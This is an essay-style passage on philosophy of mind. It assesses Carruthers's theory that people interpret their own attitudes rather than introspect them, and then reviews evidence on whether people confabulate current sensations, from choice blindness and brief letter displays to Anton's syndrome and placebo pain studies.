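In a typical study, students who strongly oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favor of one. Some feel they have little choice, because the experimenter reminds them that they already agreed to take part. Others sign a statement that they are writing freely. Only the second group then says it opposes the rise less strongly, or even supports it, although both groups typically argue equally well. The changes are often large and occur even on matters the students consider important.

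Carruthers thinks these students haven't changed their minds. They feel bad because they seem to have freely done something harmful. When they see the questionnaire, they imagine giving various answers and choose the one that feels best, which is the one that makes the essay look harmless. If researchers first ask how important tuition fees are, the students say the issue hardly matters, and then report the same opposition as before. So their belief doesn't seem to have shifted before the researchers asked about it.

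He adds that a direct question about tuition should bring the student's belief to mind. If she had direct access to that belief, she would know that she was lying, and she should feel worse. In fact, people feel better after answering.

This is a good argument that the change doesn't happen before the question, but it could happen while the student is answering. A question about tuition can prompt her to reconsider, and her answer can be the opinion she arrives at. Carruthers says there is no plausible way for the question to produce a new belief here, but on his own account she tries out several answers until one feels right, which looks a lot like making up her mind. Her report would then be true, and she would be wrong only if she said she had always thought so.

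The same problem comes up with a study Peters describes, in which people wrote an essay defending a claim they disagreed with and then unexpectedly received a significant sum of money. They became more favorable to the claim. They may have mistaken their good mood for agreement, as Carruthers would say, or the good mood may have made them agree.

Choice blindness for opinions is the other main candidate. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a survey on moral principles and on issues then in the news. They then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of some statements people had rated, so that someone who had opposed a policy now appeared to have supported it, and asked people to explain their answers. About 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

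Unlike the people with the photographs, these people were often defending a view as their current one. If they still held their original opinions, they were wrong about what they currently thought. But we know those opinions only from a tick on a rating scale. Some people may have had no settled view, and others may have come to accept the new one as they found arguments for it. The researchers took the results to show how flexible moral attitudes are. If attitudes are that flexible, there is less reason to think that the second report was false.

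### Whether confabulating feels like introspecting

Carruthers also has an argument that doesn't depend on how many attitudes people get wrong. The split-brain patient felt that he was simply reporting what he wanted, and the people in the other experiments didn't realize they were interpreting themselves either. Since self-interpretation can feel exactly like direct access, the feeling of direct access is no evidence that we have it.

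I think this argument is right but limited. Most people who believe in introspection do so at least partly because it seems obvious to them that they know their own minds, and the argument removes that reason. But it doesn't show that any particular self-report is interpretive. If I can't tell a forged banknote from a real one, I shouldn't trust a note just because it looks real to me, but most of the notes in my wallet may still be real. To generalize from the cases of confabulation to all self-reports about attitudes, Carruthers needs the further claim that his theory explains the evidence better than its rivals do.

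To explain why we would not notice this interpretation, he suggests that the mindreading system contains a rule that if someone thinks she is in a certain mental state, then she is in it. We sometimes wonder whether another person means what she says, but we hardly ever wonder this about our own words, because the rule excludes that doubt.

Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, deny that confabulating feels the same as introspecting. People usually report their own current states quickly and confidently, whereas confabulators often sound unsure. Joe, a split-brain patient, drew a saw with his left hand after the left half of his brain was shown a hammer and the right half a saw. When Gazzaniga asked why, he said "I dunno." The psychologist Thalia Wheatley told Fiala and Nichols that people who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion typically begin with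 "I don't know" when she asks them why. Zimbardo's subject only guessed that the experimenter had turned the shock down. Fiala and Nichols also point out that nobody asked any of these people whether they thought they were introspecting.

That last complaint seems fair, and if so, Carruthers has assumed something that researchers should have tested. But the examples don't help very much with attitudes, because nearly all of them answer questions about why someone did something. People may well be less sure of causes than of opinions, regardless of how they know about either. It would be more useful to compare true and false reports of present opinions, and the survey study suggests that people can defend a reversed opinion without much hesitation. Fiala and Nichols accept that the evidence on both sides is anecdotal and that low confidence wouldn't prove that introspection exists.

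If Carruthers is right that self-interpretation feels direct, attitudes could still be conscious on Rosenthal's version of the higher-order thought theory, which rules out only inference that the person notices. Carruthers objects, in a passage Peters quotes, that a pain would then be conscious even if the person had unconsciously inferred it from their own behavior, which he finds "extremely hard to accept". Carruthers therefore uses the stricter condition, which rules out unnoticed interpretation too, and concludes that there are hardly any conscious attitudes.

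### Whether people experience their intentions directly

Among attitudes, direct access is perhaps most plausible for intentions, since there seems to be an obvious difference between raising one's arm and having it go up. Carruthers cites an experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) as evidence against direct access to intentions. Participants heard a click and then lifted whichever index finger they chose. The click came from a magnet that stimulated the motor cortex on one side of the brain, and participants tended to lift the finger on the opposite side. Carruthers writes that the participants claimed to have been aware of deciding to lift that finger.

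Peters checked the original paper and found no such claim. The paper reports only that 80 percent of the subjects were unaware that the magnet had affected their responses, so they missed a cause. He adds that they may really have felt an urge to lift the finger. When Fried and colleagues (1991) electrically stimulated the supplementary motor area, patients reported an urge to move a particular part of the body, and stronger stimulation made that part move. If the magnet produced an urge in the same way, people who said they had wanted to lift the finger would have been right.

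Rimkevičius, who defends Carruthers's theory, concedes that this experiment may be too weak to support strong conclusions. He points to better studies in which people deny making a decision they did make. His evidence for the opposite mistake, claiming a decision one didn't make, is choice blindness, which again concerns past choices.

Peters's main argument is about a patient with two disorders. In anarchic hand syndrome, a hand makes purposeful movements that its owner can't control. One woman was at dinner with her parents when her left hand, to her dismay, put leftover fish bones into her mouth. In utilization behavior, people use whatever objects are in front of them and see nothing odd about it. For instance, they may brush their teeth in a doctor's office because there is a toothbrush on the table.

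If people learn their intentions by interpreting their behavior, we might expect the woman at dinner to infer that she wanted the fish bones. Carruthers could reply that her mindreading system works well enough to rule out this senseless interpretation, whereas the system is damaged in people with utilization behavior. There is some independent evidence of such damage. But the psychologist Anthony Marcel described a patient who had an anarchic left hand and showed utilization behavior with the right. On this account, his mindreading system would have to be both intact and damaged. Peters concludes that mindreading can't be the only way people know their intentions.

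I'm not convinced by the case of the patient with both disorders. Rimkevičius replies that it is just as awkward for a theory of introspection, since an introspective mechanism would also have to work for one hand and fail for the other. A difference between two hands in one person is more likely to come from what the system receives than from the system itself. Perhaps some feeling accompanies the movements of only one hand. Peters considers this explanation for each disorder separately and finds it less plausible than damage to the mindreading system, but the patient with both seems to make it more plausible.

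That feeling might be what Peters means when he suggests that we sometimes experience intentions directly. It might also be an urge, like the ones Fried's patients reported, and Carruthers already accepts that we know felt desires without interpretation. So the evidence gives us some reason to believe that we have direct access to urges. It gives us less reason to believe that we have direct access to decisions, such as a decision to quit smoking or to take a job in another city next year.

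### Interpretation as a fallback

The philosopher Alvin Goldman accepts that people sometimes confabulate their attitudes. He thinks they normally introspect, and that they interpret themselves only when introspection gives them no answer. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled account of when people use each method. Without one, Goldman can attribute every correct report to introspection and every mistake to interpretation, whatever the experiments find.

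A fairly natural account, though, is that people introspect attitudes they have now, and interpret themselves when the attitude is in the past, when they never had it, or when the question is about a cause. This covers the split-brain patient, the photographs and last week's opinions, which are most of the clear mistakes. It also predicts these mistakes, since in none of these cases did people have a relevant present attitude to introspect.

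Carruthers can still say that a theory with one method is simpler than a theory with two. He also has some evidence that the ability to read other minds and the ability to know one's own go together. Rimkevičius reports a study by Nicholson, Carruthers and colleagues (2019) in which people who did worse at reading other minds also did worse at explicitly judging their own certainty, whether or not they were autistic. But both tasks require a grasp of concepts like belief and knowledge, so someone who struggled with those concepts would do badly at both even if she had a separate way of detecting her own beliefs.

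The tuition essays and the reversed survey are the hardest results for Goldman to explain. The students were asked what they thought at that moment about a subject they cared about, so they should have had an attitude to introspect. Goldman would have to say either that they had changed their minds by the time they answered or that they fell back on interpretation for no obvious reason. I think the first is at least as likely as Carruthers's explanation, and it would mean that hardly any of these experiments show people confabulating a present attitude. It would help to know what the students did next. If they signed a petition against the fee rise an hour after saying they didn't mind it, they probably never changed their minds.

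## How a person comes to think that she is having a sensation

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that we learn about ourselves in much the same way that we learn about other people. Carruthers largely agrees but limits the claim to the non-sensory parts of the mind, such as judgments and decisions. Alex Byrne, who reviewed *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Ryle never explicitly discussed how someone knows that she has an itch.

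Carruthers doesn't devote much of the book to the question either. He says in the preface that he considers our awareness of sensory states "relatively unproblematic", and he thinks most theories agree. Nisbett and Wilson also assumed that people know their current sensations. But Carruthers describes a mechanism, so we can ask whether it would work.

### From percept to self-attribution

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, uses the example of someone who sees a man bending over. The process has four steps:

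1. Her visual system classifies what is in front of her and attaches the concepts "man" and "bending over" to the percept.
2. Because she is attending to the sight, her brain broadcasts the percept with its concepts attached.
3. Her mindreading system receives the broadcast.
4. The mindreading system already has the concept of seeing, which it needs for working out what other people can see. It applies this concept to the percept and produces the thought "I am seeing a man bending over."

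This process does not depend on where she is standing, what she is doing or what else is on her mind. A bystander, by contrast, would have to follow her gaze to find out what she was seeing.

Carruthers thinks it is obvious why the mindreading system receives sights and sounds. It needs a smile or a remark as input to work out what someone means by it. With that input and the concept of seeing, the system can attribute the seeing to the person herself, so she doesn't need an extra organ that scans mental states, like the inner perception that Armstrong proposed.

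This explanation works better for sights and sounds than for itches, because a person doesn't need to feel her own itches to understand someone else's smile. Carruthers can say that the brain broadcasts any sensation a person attends to, even to systems that have no use for it. That is plausible, but then the case for direct access to bodily sensations depends on global workspace theory and gets no extra support from what mindreading requires.

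### Computation without interpretation

Carruthers allows that the last step may involve some computation, since something has to register that the percept is visual and match it with the right concept. But this matching needn't draw on the person's behavior, her circumstances or the rest of her mental life, so it isn't interpretive in his sense. The thought that one is seeing a man can therefore count as "non-inferential" if the word means "without interpretation", though not if it means "without computation".

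Byrne compares this with ordinary perception. We can see that something is red or dimpled without knowing its recent history or whether it is a strawberry. This takes a lot of visual processing, but the processing isn't much like working out why a colleague is in a bad mood.

Byrne uses a comparison with color perception, which is sometimes mistaken, to show that non-interpretive access needn't be reliable. In principle, a person could have non-interpretive access to her sensations and still be wrong about most of them. She could also be very reliable about states she knows only by interpretation, if she had much better evidence than anyone else. The only connection Byrne finds between reliability and interpretation is that infallible access couldn't be interpretive, because interpretation relies on background assumptions that are bound to be wrong sometimes.

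False reports of sensations therefore wouldn't by themselves refute Carruthers. Someone who briefly mistakes a very cold touch for a hot one makes an ordinary error by applying the wrong concept to a real sensation. A confabulated report would have to come from something other than the sensation, such as what she expected to feel.

### Judgments that come with the percept

The visual system has to attach concepts to a percept before the brain broadcasts it. The mindreading system specializes in minds and probably can't tell a man from a coat stand by itself. If it received only colors and outlines, it could conclude at most that the person was seeing something of roughly that color and shape. But people say they see a man, a tomato or a friend's face.

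This is why Carruthers has to make an exception for perceptual judgments. Seeing something as a man already involves judging that it is one, and because that judgment is part of the percept, the mindreading system receives it. He also makes an exception for felt desires, so his distinction is really between what the brain broadcasts, which includes a few attitudes along with sensations, and what it doesn't.

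How many of her own attitudes a person has to infer depends on which concepts the brain can attach to a percept. "Man" and "tomato" clearly can attach. "Tumor" is less certain. A radiologist says she sees a tumor where a student sees a gray smudge, but it isn't clear whether she perceives the tumor or quickly infers it. The same question arises with the stockings. If "best" could attach to the feel of the knit as "smooth" does, the shopper wouldn't have to infer that she judges this pair the best. It probably can't, because judging which of four pairs is the best quality involves comparing them and having some idea of what makes a good stocking. "Nice" seems more likely to attach.

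The exception may also be less important than it seems. A visitor to a wax museum can know that the guard by the door is made of wax and still see the figure as a guard. The concept of a guard comes with her percept, but she doesn't believe that a guard is standing there. She knows directly how the figure looks to her, but needs something besides the percept to know whether she believes it is a guard. In ordinary cases this makes no practical difference, because we believe what we see. Still, it suggests that the exception gives people direct access to how things look to them, which is close to a sensation anyway, and not to what they believe about those things.

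### Seeing a tomato and touching one

Byrne treats the step from a percept to a self-attribution as an inference from the world to the mind. For example:

1. There is a red tomato there.
2. So I see a red tomato.

The idea that people learn about their own minds by attending to the world comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I think it will rain, I consider the clouds, not my own mind. Carruthers accepts this kind of account for experiences but rejects it for beliefs.

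Such inferences are odd, and Byrne calls them "mad", a word he borrows from the philosopher Matt Boyle. The fact that there is a tomato somewhere is poor evidence that I see it. "It will rain" is equally poor evidence for "I believe it will rain." But Byrne has defended the inference from one to the other, and he thinks it can give someone knowledge of her belief even when the premise is false. Someone might reason from the false premise "Carruthers was born in Uganda" to "I believe that Carruthers was born in Uganda." Her conclusion is true, because she couldn't have reasoned from the premise without believing it.

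Inferences about perception have no such guarantee. Someone holding a tomato in the dark may feel that it is ripe and conclude that it is red. If she then infers that she sees a red tomato, she is wrong. So the premise that the tomato is red can't justify the conclusion that she sees a red tomato, unless something about the premise shows that the information came through her eyes.

The shopper with numb fingers could make the same mistake in the other direction. She can see that the knit is smooth, and if she moves from "there is a smooth knit here" to "I feel a smooth knit", she reports a feeling she doesn't have. But she hasn't relied on her behavior or circumstances, so by Carruthers's definition she hasn't interpreted herself either.

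Carruthers answers that the mindreading system can tell from a percept's content that it is visual. Byrne finds his remarks on this insightful but thinks he seriously underplays the difficulties. The basic idea seems reasonable, because sight shows a tomato from one side, at some distance and in a particular shade of red, whereas touch gives its firmness, weight and warmth. The woman in the dark believes that her tomato is red, but no shade of red appears to her. A system that used the percept itself, rather than just a sentence about a tomato, would rarely confuse sight with touch.

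Telling sight from visual imagination would be harder for the system, since an imagined tomato also has a shade and a near side. The system might use the fact that images are usually fainter than percepts, but it might also use the fact that the person has just tried to imagine a tomato, or that her eyes are shut. If it did, the process would be partly interpretive, because these facts concern her circumstances and her other mental life. She might then know directly that she was having a visual experience of something red, but rely partly on interpretation to know that she was seeing it rather than imagining it. Carruthers counts both seeing and imagining among the states we know directly, and he may be right, but the broadcast doesn't guarantee it.

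Itches are simpler because an itch is already a sensation, and nobody can see or hear one in her own elbow. The step from "there is an itch in my elbow" to "I feel an itch" therefore adds almost nothing. This makes the mechanism most convincing for bodily sensations, although Carruthers's explanation of why the mindreading system receives percepts fits them least well.

### Whether the mindreading system does the work

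Byrne also questions whether the mindreading system is involved at all. He distinguishes two senses in which it might have access to a percept. It might have the percept's information about the world, such as that there is a red tomato there, or it might have the information that the person is seeing a red tomato. The broadcast uncontroversially gives it information about the tomato, but the memory and reasoning systems receive the same information. So the broadcast gives us no reason to think that the mindreading system, in particular, produces the thought "I see a red tomato."

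Carruthers could reply that this thought contains the concept of seeing, and that the mindreading system is the one that handles such concepts. That makes it a natural candidate for forming the thought, but it doesn't show that no other system could, and Byrne finds no further argument in the book. Whether another system could form the thought matters for Carruthers's claim that we use one system for ourselves and for others, but much less for whether people confabulate sensations, because a separate system could work from the percept just as directly.

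### Whether beliefs should be as easy to report as sensations

In a commentary on Carruthers's 2009 paper, the psychologists Friedman and Petrashek argued that the mindreading system must have access to a person's beliefs as well as her percepts. If you learn that Louise is an expert in British history, you can conclude that she knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 only because you believe this yourself. So your mindreading system must be able to use your belief. If it can use a percept to produce "I am seeing a man bending over", it should also be able to use the belief to produce "I believe that the battle took place in 1066", which would make beliefs as easy to report as experiences.

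Byrne thinks this argument relies on the same ambiguity. To work out what Louise knows, the mindreading system needs only the date of the battle, not the information that you believe the battle happened then. According to Byrne, Carruthers discusses the objection in his book and doesn't accept it, but never points out the ambiguity.

But I don't think pointing it out would solve Carruthers's problem. On his account, the mindreading system goes from information about a man or a tomato to a thought about seeing. If it has the date of the battle, it could presumably go in the same way to a thought about believing. That step is safer, because a person can't reason from a premise she doesn't believe, whereas she can easily know about a tomato without seeing it. As Byrne notes, belief is usually supposed to be the best case for an account of this kind.

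Carruthers tries to block the step with a dilemma. To find out whether I believe that whales are mammals, I have to ask myself whether they are. If the answer comes as a sentence in inner speech, I have to interpret the sentence to know what I believe. If it comes as a judgment with no words or images, Carruthers says, whatever system attributes the belief to me would need information that this judgment is occurring, which amounts to a form of inner sense.

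Byrne replies that people reason from beliefs all the time without first detecting that they have them. Someone who hears a kettle whistling may infer that the water is boiling. She doesn't have to notice that she believes the kettle is whistling. Similarly, she can reason from "whales are mammals" to "I believe that whales are mammals" without any inner sense.

Byrne seems to be right, and the dilemma fails if the belief can serve as a premise. Carruthers then has to rely on his claim that the brain doesn't broadcast judgments. If it doesn't, a silent judgment about whales never reaches the mindreading system, so the system can't reason from it. But he still needs to explain how the date of the battle reaches the system. Perhaps memory supplies the date in inner speech, or perhaps the system can consult stored facts for some purposes without being able to attribute the beliefs to their owner.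 Both are possible, but they look somewhat designed to protect the theory. And the main evidence that the brain doesn't broadcast judgments came from the experiments on attitudes, most of which have other explanations.

If Friedman and Petrashek are right, Carruthers should add beliefs to the states that people know directly. Their argument gives him no reason to remove sensations.

### Whether people interpret their sensations too

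Pereplyotchik (2009), in *Global broadcasting and self-interpretation*, denies that global workspace theory implies non-interpretive access to sensations. He argues that people interpret themselves whenever they attribute any kind of mental state to themselves, a view he derives from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars.

Sellars imagined people who can talk about public objects and behavior but not about minds. One of them, Jones, proposes that inner episodes, which he models on speech, explain why people act intelligently even when they aren't talking. He later adds sense impressions to explain why someone may say she sees a red triangle when there isn't one. His neighbors learn to apply this theory to each other and then to themselves. If our concept of a sensation came from such a theory, then a person who says she has a sensation is applying the theory to herself.

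Byrne's distinction supports part of this view. The broadcast carries information about a tomato, so some further process has to introduce the idea of seeing it. Whether that process is interpretive depends on the definition. Pereplyotchik counts any application of our everyday theory of minds to oneself as interpretive, while Carruthers counts only processes that draw on the person's circumstances, behavior or other mental life. They could therefore agree about everything that happens between the percept and the thought and still disagree about whether to call it interpretation.

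In Sellars's story, people eventually learn to report their thoughts and impressions without observing their own behavior, so the story doesn't show that they need behavioral evidence each time. A physicist may likewise learn what an electron is from a theory and later say that one has just passed through a cloud chamber as soon as she sees its trail. She couldn't have the concept without the theory, but she doesn't work through the theory every time she uses the concept.

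The disagreement is about more than words if people use their circumstances to find out what they feel. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that the system Carruthers describes for reading other minds can also read one's own, with no distinct introspective access even to perceptual states. One can imagine the system judging that a friend sees a tomato by combining the tomato's position with the direction of the friend's gaze. To judge that one sees the tomato oneself, it could use the direction of one's own gaze instead.

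But people often report sensations that their circumstances give them no reason to expect. Someone who closes her eyes and presses gently on the lids will see patches of light, though there are none in front of her. She can also notice an itch with no apparent cause before she moves to scratch it. In cases like these, the evidence available to an onlooker would lead her to the wrong answer or to none. So it is very unlikely that people always rely on such evidence to learn about their sensations. They might still rely on it when a sensation is faint or ambiguous.

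The two views make different predictions about the shopper with numb fingers. If she works out what she feels from her circumstances, watching her hand slide over a smooth stocking should make her think she feels the knit. On Carruthers's account, it shouldn't, because her brain has no percept of touch to broadcast.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik held nearly the same view as Pereplyotchik. She argued in 1993 that we seem to know our own minds directly only because we have become expert at applying our theory of mind to ourselves. Similarly, a chess master seems to just see that a king is in danger, though she needed years of study to do so. Gopnik did allow that we may have a vague awareness that something is going on in our minds, which she called the "Cartesian buzz".

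Her evidence came from children. In one task, a three-year-old opens a candy box and finds pencils inside. When asked what she thought was in the box before she opened it, she often says pencils. She also often says that another child, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains pencils. Children stop making both mistakes at about the same age, which suggests that they use the same understanding of belief for themselves and for others.

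The child is wrong about a past belief, however, so the task doesn't show how she knows what she believes now, let alone what she sees. In related work, Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter found that three-year-olds were much better at remembering what they had just seen or imagined than what they had just believed. Gopnik can explain this by saying that children understand seeing earlier than believing, and Carruthers by saying that they know their percepts and images directly, so the finding doesn't favor either view.

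In the table, a dash means that the argument described here takes no position on that kind of state.

| | Sensations | Emotions | Attitudes | Causes of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson | Direct knowledge | Better knowledge than observers have | Better knowledge than observers have | Inference from what is plausible |
| Carruthers | Direct recognition from the percept | Direct for current feelings | Interpretation, except for perceptual judgments and felt desires | Interpretation |
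| Byrne | Inference from the world to the mind | – | The same kind of inference, for beliefs | – |
| Friedman and Petrashek | – | – | Direct for at least some beliefs | – |
| Pereplyotchik | Interpretation | Interpretation | Interpretation | – |
| Langland-Hassan | No distinct introspective access | No distinct introspective access | No distinct introspective access | – |
| Gopnik | Interpretation, apart from the "buzz" | – | Interpretation | – |

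## Whether people confabulate current sensations

The shopper with numb fingers, who says she feels a smooth knit because she can see one, is invented. To show that a real person had done the same thing, researchers would have to establish four facts about what she said:

- She meant it, and wasn't just guessing because an experimenter wanted an answer.
- It was false.
- It was about a sensation she was having at the time. A claim about the stocking, about the cause of the feeling or about what she felt a minute ago doesn't count.
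- It came from what she expected to feel, or from a theory about what people feel in her situation.

Confabulated reports can be true, but researchers can only recognize the false ones. The last requirement rules out ordinary mistakes.

It is hard to show that a report is both false and caused by expectation, because expectations can change what people feel. If a shopper expects a knit to be smooth and it therefore feels smooth to her, her report that it feels smooth is true, even though expectation shaped it. Nearly every supposed case of confabulated sensation could be explained this way.

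### Jam and tea

In the jam and tea version of the choice blindness experiments, people described what they were tasting or smelling at the time. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket and recruited 180 shoppers. Each shopper tried two jams and two teas, chose a favorite of each, and then sampled each favorite again while explaining the choice. The jars had a lid at both ends and a divider inside. For either the jam or the tea, an experimenter secretly turned both jars over, so the second sample actually came from the one the shopper hadn't chosen.

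Only about 14 percent of the shoppers objected on the spot, for both jam and tea. Another 6 or 7 percent said at the end that they had noticed something. Even by the most generous count, shoppers detected fewer than half the switches between the most dissimilar pairs, which were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and teas that smelled of mango and Pernod (an aniseed spirit).

The shoppers were almost certainly sincere. Many were astonished to learn about the trick, and the experimenters revealed it before asking directly whether anyone had noticed, which should have encouraged people to say yes. But it isn't clear that they said anything false about a sensation. A shopper with a spoonful of grapefruit jam who says "this is the one I picked" is wrong about which jam she chose. If she adds that she likes it because it is sharp, she may still be right about how it tastes. She would be confabulating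 a sensation if she said she tasted cinnamon when she didn't.

Hall and colleagues scored the explanations for signs that people had noticed a change. In about 12 percent of the switched trials, people suspected nothing but described the sample as stronger, weaker, sweeter or otherwise different from the first time. The researchers counted these trials as detections, which brings the total to about a third. The descriptions also look like accurate reports of a present taste by people who were wrong about which jar it came from.

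The two thirds who mentioned no difference rated the two samples easy to tell apart, so they could probably taste the difference. But someone who doesn't compare the present taste with the remembered one will miss the switch, even if she tastes both samples accurately. Expectation may also have changed the taste itself. Hall and colleagues cite earlier findings that a cherry drink colored orange seems to taste of orange, and that white wine colored pink tastes sweeter. Similarly, a shopper who expects cinnamon-apple may find grapefruit a little spicy, and her report that it tastes spicy would then be true.

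The recordings would still show that the shoppers were describing what they tasted if listeners who didn't know which jam was on the spoon could identify it from the descriptions.

### Letters that weren't there

In the early 1960s, the psychologist George Sperling showed people twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. They felt they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. If a tone sounded just after the letters vanished, indicating which row to report, they could name most of that row. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether people briefly experience all the letters or only think they do.

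In *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations*, de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) put pseudo-letters (shapes that resemble letters) in the parts of the display that people didn't have to report. People still felt that there had been only letters. The researchers conclude that people reconstruct letters from partial information about their shapes, and that this information and expectation together produce the feeling of seeing.

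"There were only letters" is a false statement about the display, but "It looked to me as if there were only letters" describes an experience and may well be true. The researchers call the effect an illusion. People would be confabulating a sensation only if they believed they had experienced a full set of distinct letters when they had experienced only a few letters and some vague shapes. That is possible, but showing it would require knowing how much they experienced, which is what the dispute is about.

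Timing is also a problem, because the display had gone by the time people answered. *Seeing Ɔ, remembering C* (2023) points out that testing people at a single moment can't distinguish an illusion of perception from an illusion of memory. Someone may see a backward C correctly and remember it as a normal one a moment later. Testing at two delays would help. Perception is over by both, so if false letters are more common at the longer delay, at least some of them must arise in memory.

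*“Normal” Hallucinations and Attention* (2021) describes a study by Arien Mack and colleagues in which people looked at four circles in the corners of a screen and some small letters in the middle. A tone after each display indicated whether to report the circles or the letters. On the 101st trial, the experimenters showed no letters. The tone was the one for the circles, but the experimenters then asked for the letters as well, and most people entered some.

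After seeing letters on a hundred displays, a person who remembers none on the latest one will probably assume that she missed them, and guess. Typing a guess isn't a sincere claim to have seen anything. Aru and Bachmann repeated the experiment and improved it by also asking how clear the letters had been, which let people indicate that they were guessing.

*The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* (2016) provides better evidence that people sincerely believe their reports. People watched videos of magic tricks and wrote down what they had been shown. One trick used no object, yet a third of the viewers reported one. Nobody had asked them about an object, and those who reported one found the trick more surprising and more magical than the others did, so they seem to have believed their own reports. But they wrote their descriptions after the video had ended. They may have seen an empty hand, inferred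 that it had held something, and later remembered seeing the object.

### Patients who deny that they are blind

Damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, usually from a stroke, can blind a person whose eyes still work and whose pupils still respond to light. In Anton's syndrome, a rare complication, the patient denies being blind. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied that she had lost her sight, and made up accounts of her surroundings.

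This is the best candidate so far for confabulation about a current sensation. A person who keeps walking into things presumably isn't pretending to see. Her collisions and her brain damage are both evidence that she can't see, and she is talking about the present. Since the details she gives don't come through her eyes, they probably come from what she expects to be there.

The main doubt is about what she is reporting. "There is a window over there" is about the room, and "my sight is fine" is about an ability. Even "I see a window" might describe a real visual state, because she may be vividly imagining a window and taking the image for sight. *Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak, 1995) describes a patient who had lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex and denied being blind, but could still form visual images. Such a patient has a visual experience but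 is wrong about what kind it is, which would be an easy mistake without working vision to compare it with.

Nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (2014) favors the idea that damage to connections deeper in the brain is often responsible. Perhaps the regions that produce speech receive no signal that vision is gone. If so, these patients resemble Gazzaniga's split-brain patient, who explained an action that the half of his brain controlling speech hadn't started.

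Blindness alone doesn't seem to cause the syndrome. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (2014) describes a 57-year-old man whose earlier strokes had left him able to perceive only light. He didn't deny his blindness then, but he developed the syndrome after another stroke five years later.

The man's history counts against the view that people normally infer that they are seeing. After the first strokes, his eyes were open and the lights were presumably on, so he had all the evidence an onlooker would have for saying that he could see, yet he knew that he couldn't. He believed that he could see only after further damage. Anton's syndrome is therefore fairly good evidence that people can confabulate seeing when part of the brain fails, but it doesn't suggest that healthy people find out what they see in the same way.

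### The dental patient

In defending his theory, Rosenthal uses the example of a dental patient who complains of pain during drilling, though an injection has numbed the tooth. The dentist explains that the nerve can't be sending any pain signals, and that the patient is probably feeling fear along with the vibration of the drill. When the drilling starts again, the patient says he feels the vibration and some fear, but no pain.

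If the explanation is right, the patient expected drilling to hurt and so sincerely reported a pain he didn't have. However, philosophers tell the story as an anecdote, with no control group or measurements. Dental injections also sometimes fail, so he may really have been in pain.

Even if the injection worked, the patient may have been in pain. People who have lost a leg can feel pain in the missing foot, so pain doesn't require a signal from the part that seems to hurt. Fear and vibration may have caused real pain that stopped when the dentist reassured him. His later report of only vibration and fear doesn't show whether he had been in pain, because he could say the same thing if the pain had simply stopped.

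The case may not be confabulation even if there was no pain. The patient did feel something unpleasant in his jaw, and he may have mistaken it for pain, much as someone might mistake cold for heat. His expectations would have made that mistake more likely.

### Placebo pain relief

When a sham treatment makes people report less pain, it may have weakened the signals from the body. Or it may have left those signals unchanged and reduced how much pain the brain produces in response. Or people may feel the same pain and only rate it lower. The report is false only in the last case.

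Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, tested this on 392 people. The researchers put the same cream on two areas of skin, but described it as a painkiller called Prodicaine on one and as an ordinary cream on the other. They then secretly applied less heat to the "Prodicaine" skin so that people would believe the cream worked. Afterward, they scanned people's brains while applying equal heat to both areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, average pain ratings were 0.129 with "Prodicaine" and 0.183 without it. Ratings of painful pressure also fell, although the training had used only heat.

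The researchers looked at two patterns of brain activity. The first, the Neurologic Pain Signature, rises with the strength of a painful stimulus and mainly tracks nociception, the processing of signals from tissue that is damaged or in danger. It didn't fall, and the data favored no effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. The second pattern, which tracks differences in pain ratings that the stimulus and the first pattern don't explain, did fall.

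*Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018) combined 20 studies with a total of 603 participants. Placebo treatments lowered pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations and the Neurologic Pain Signature by only 0.08.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues stress that pain depends partly on how the brain evaluates what is happening, so people may feel less pain while the nociceptive signals from the skin are unchanged. The results count against the idea that placebos mostly work by weakening those signals, but they don't show whether people felt less pain or only talked themselves into lower ratings.

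The drop in the second pattern is some evidence that the pain changed, but not very strong evidence, because researchers built that pattern to predict ratings, and a change in how people choose a number might affect it too. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues doubt that people were only trying to please the experimenters, partly because those who said they expected more from the cream didn't show a larger drop in the pattern. But stated expectations didn't predict relief from pressure pain either, so they may be a poor measure of what people expected.

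Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) searched the same 603 scans region by region in *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*. Placebos slightly reduced activity in several regions that respond to pain, including parts of the insula. People who reported more relief tended to show larger reductions in those regions and in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. The researchers say these changes may reflect nociception, but also emotion and decision-making.

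If some placebo relief exists only in what people say, it is most likely to occur in people who were only told that a treatment works. Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, compared studies of this kind with studies that also gave people an experience of relief, as the Prodicaine training did. Words alone lowered pain ratings by 9.2 points out of 100, and words plus experience lowered them by 12.2, but the difference shrank to 1.3 points after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, baseline pain and differences between studies. Activity in sensory areas and the insula fell more when people also had the experience. It still fell in parts of these areas with words alone, which is some sign that more than the ratings changed.

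The most likely explanation of placebo relief is that people mostly do feel less pain. Smaller studies have also found that placebos cause the body to release its own opioids, which would be surprising if only people's pain ratings changed. Some of the effect may be confabulation, but these studies can't separate that part from real relief.

### Emotions

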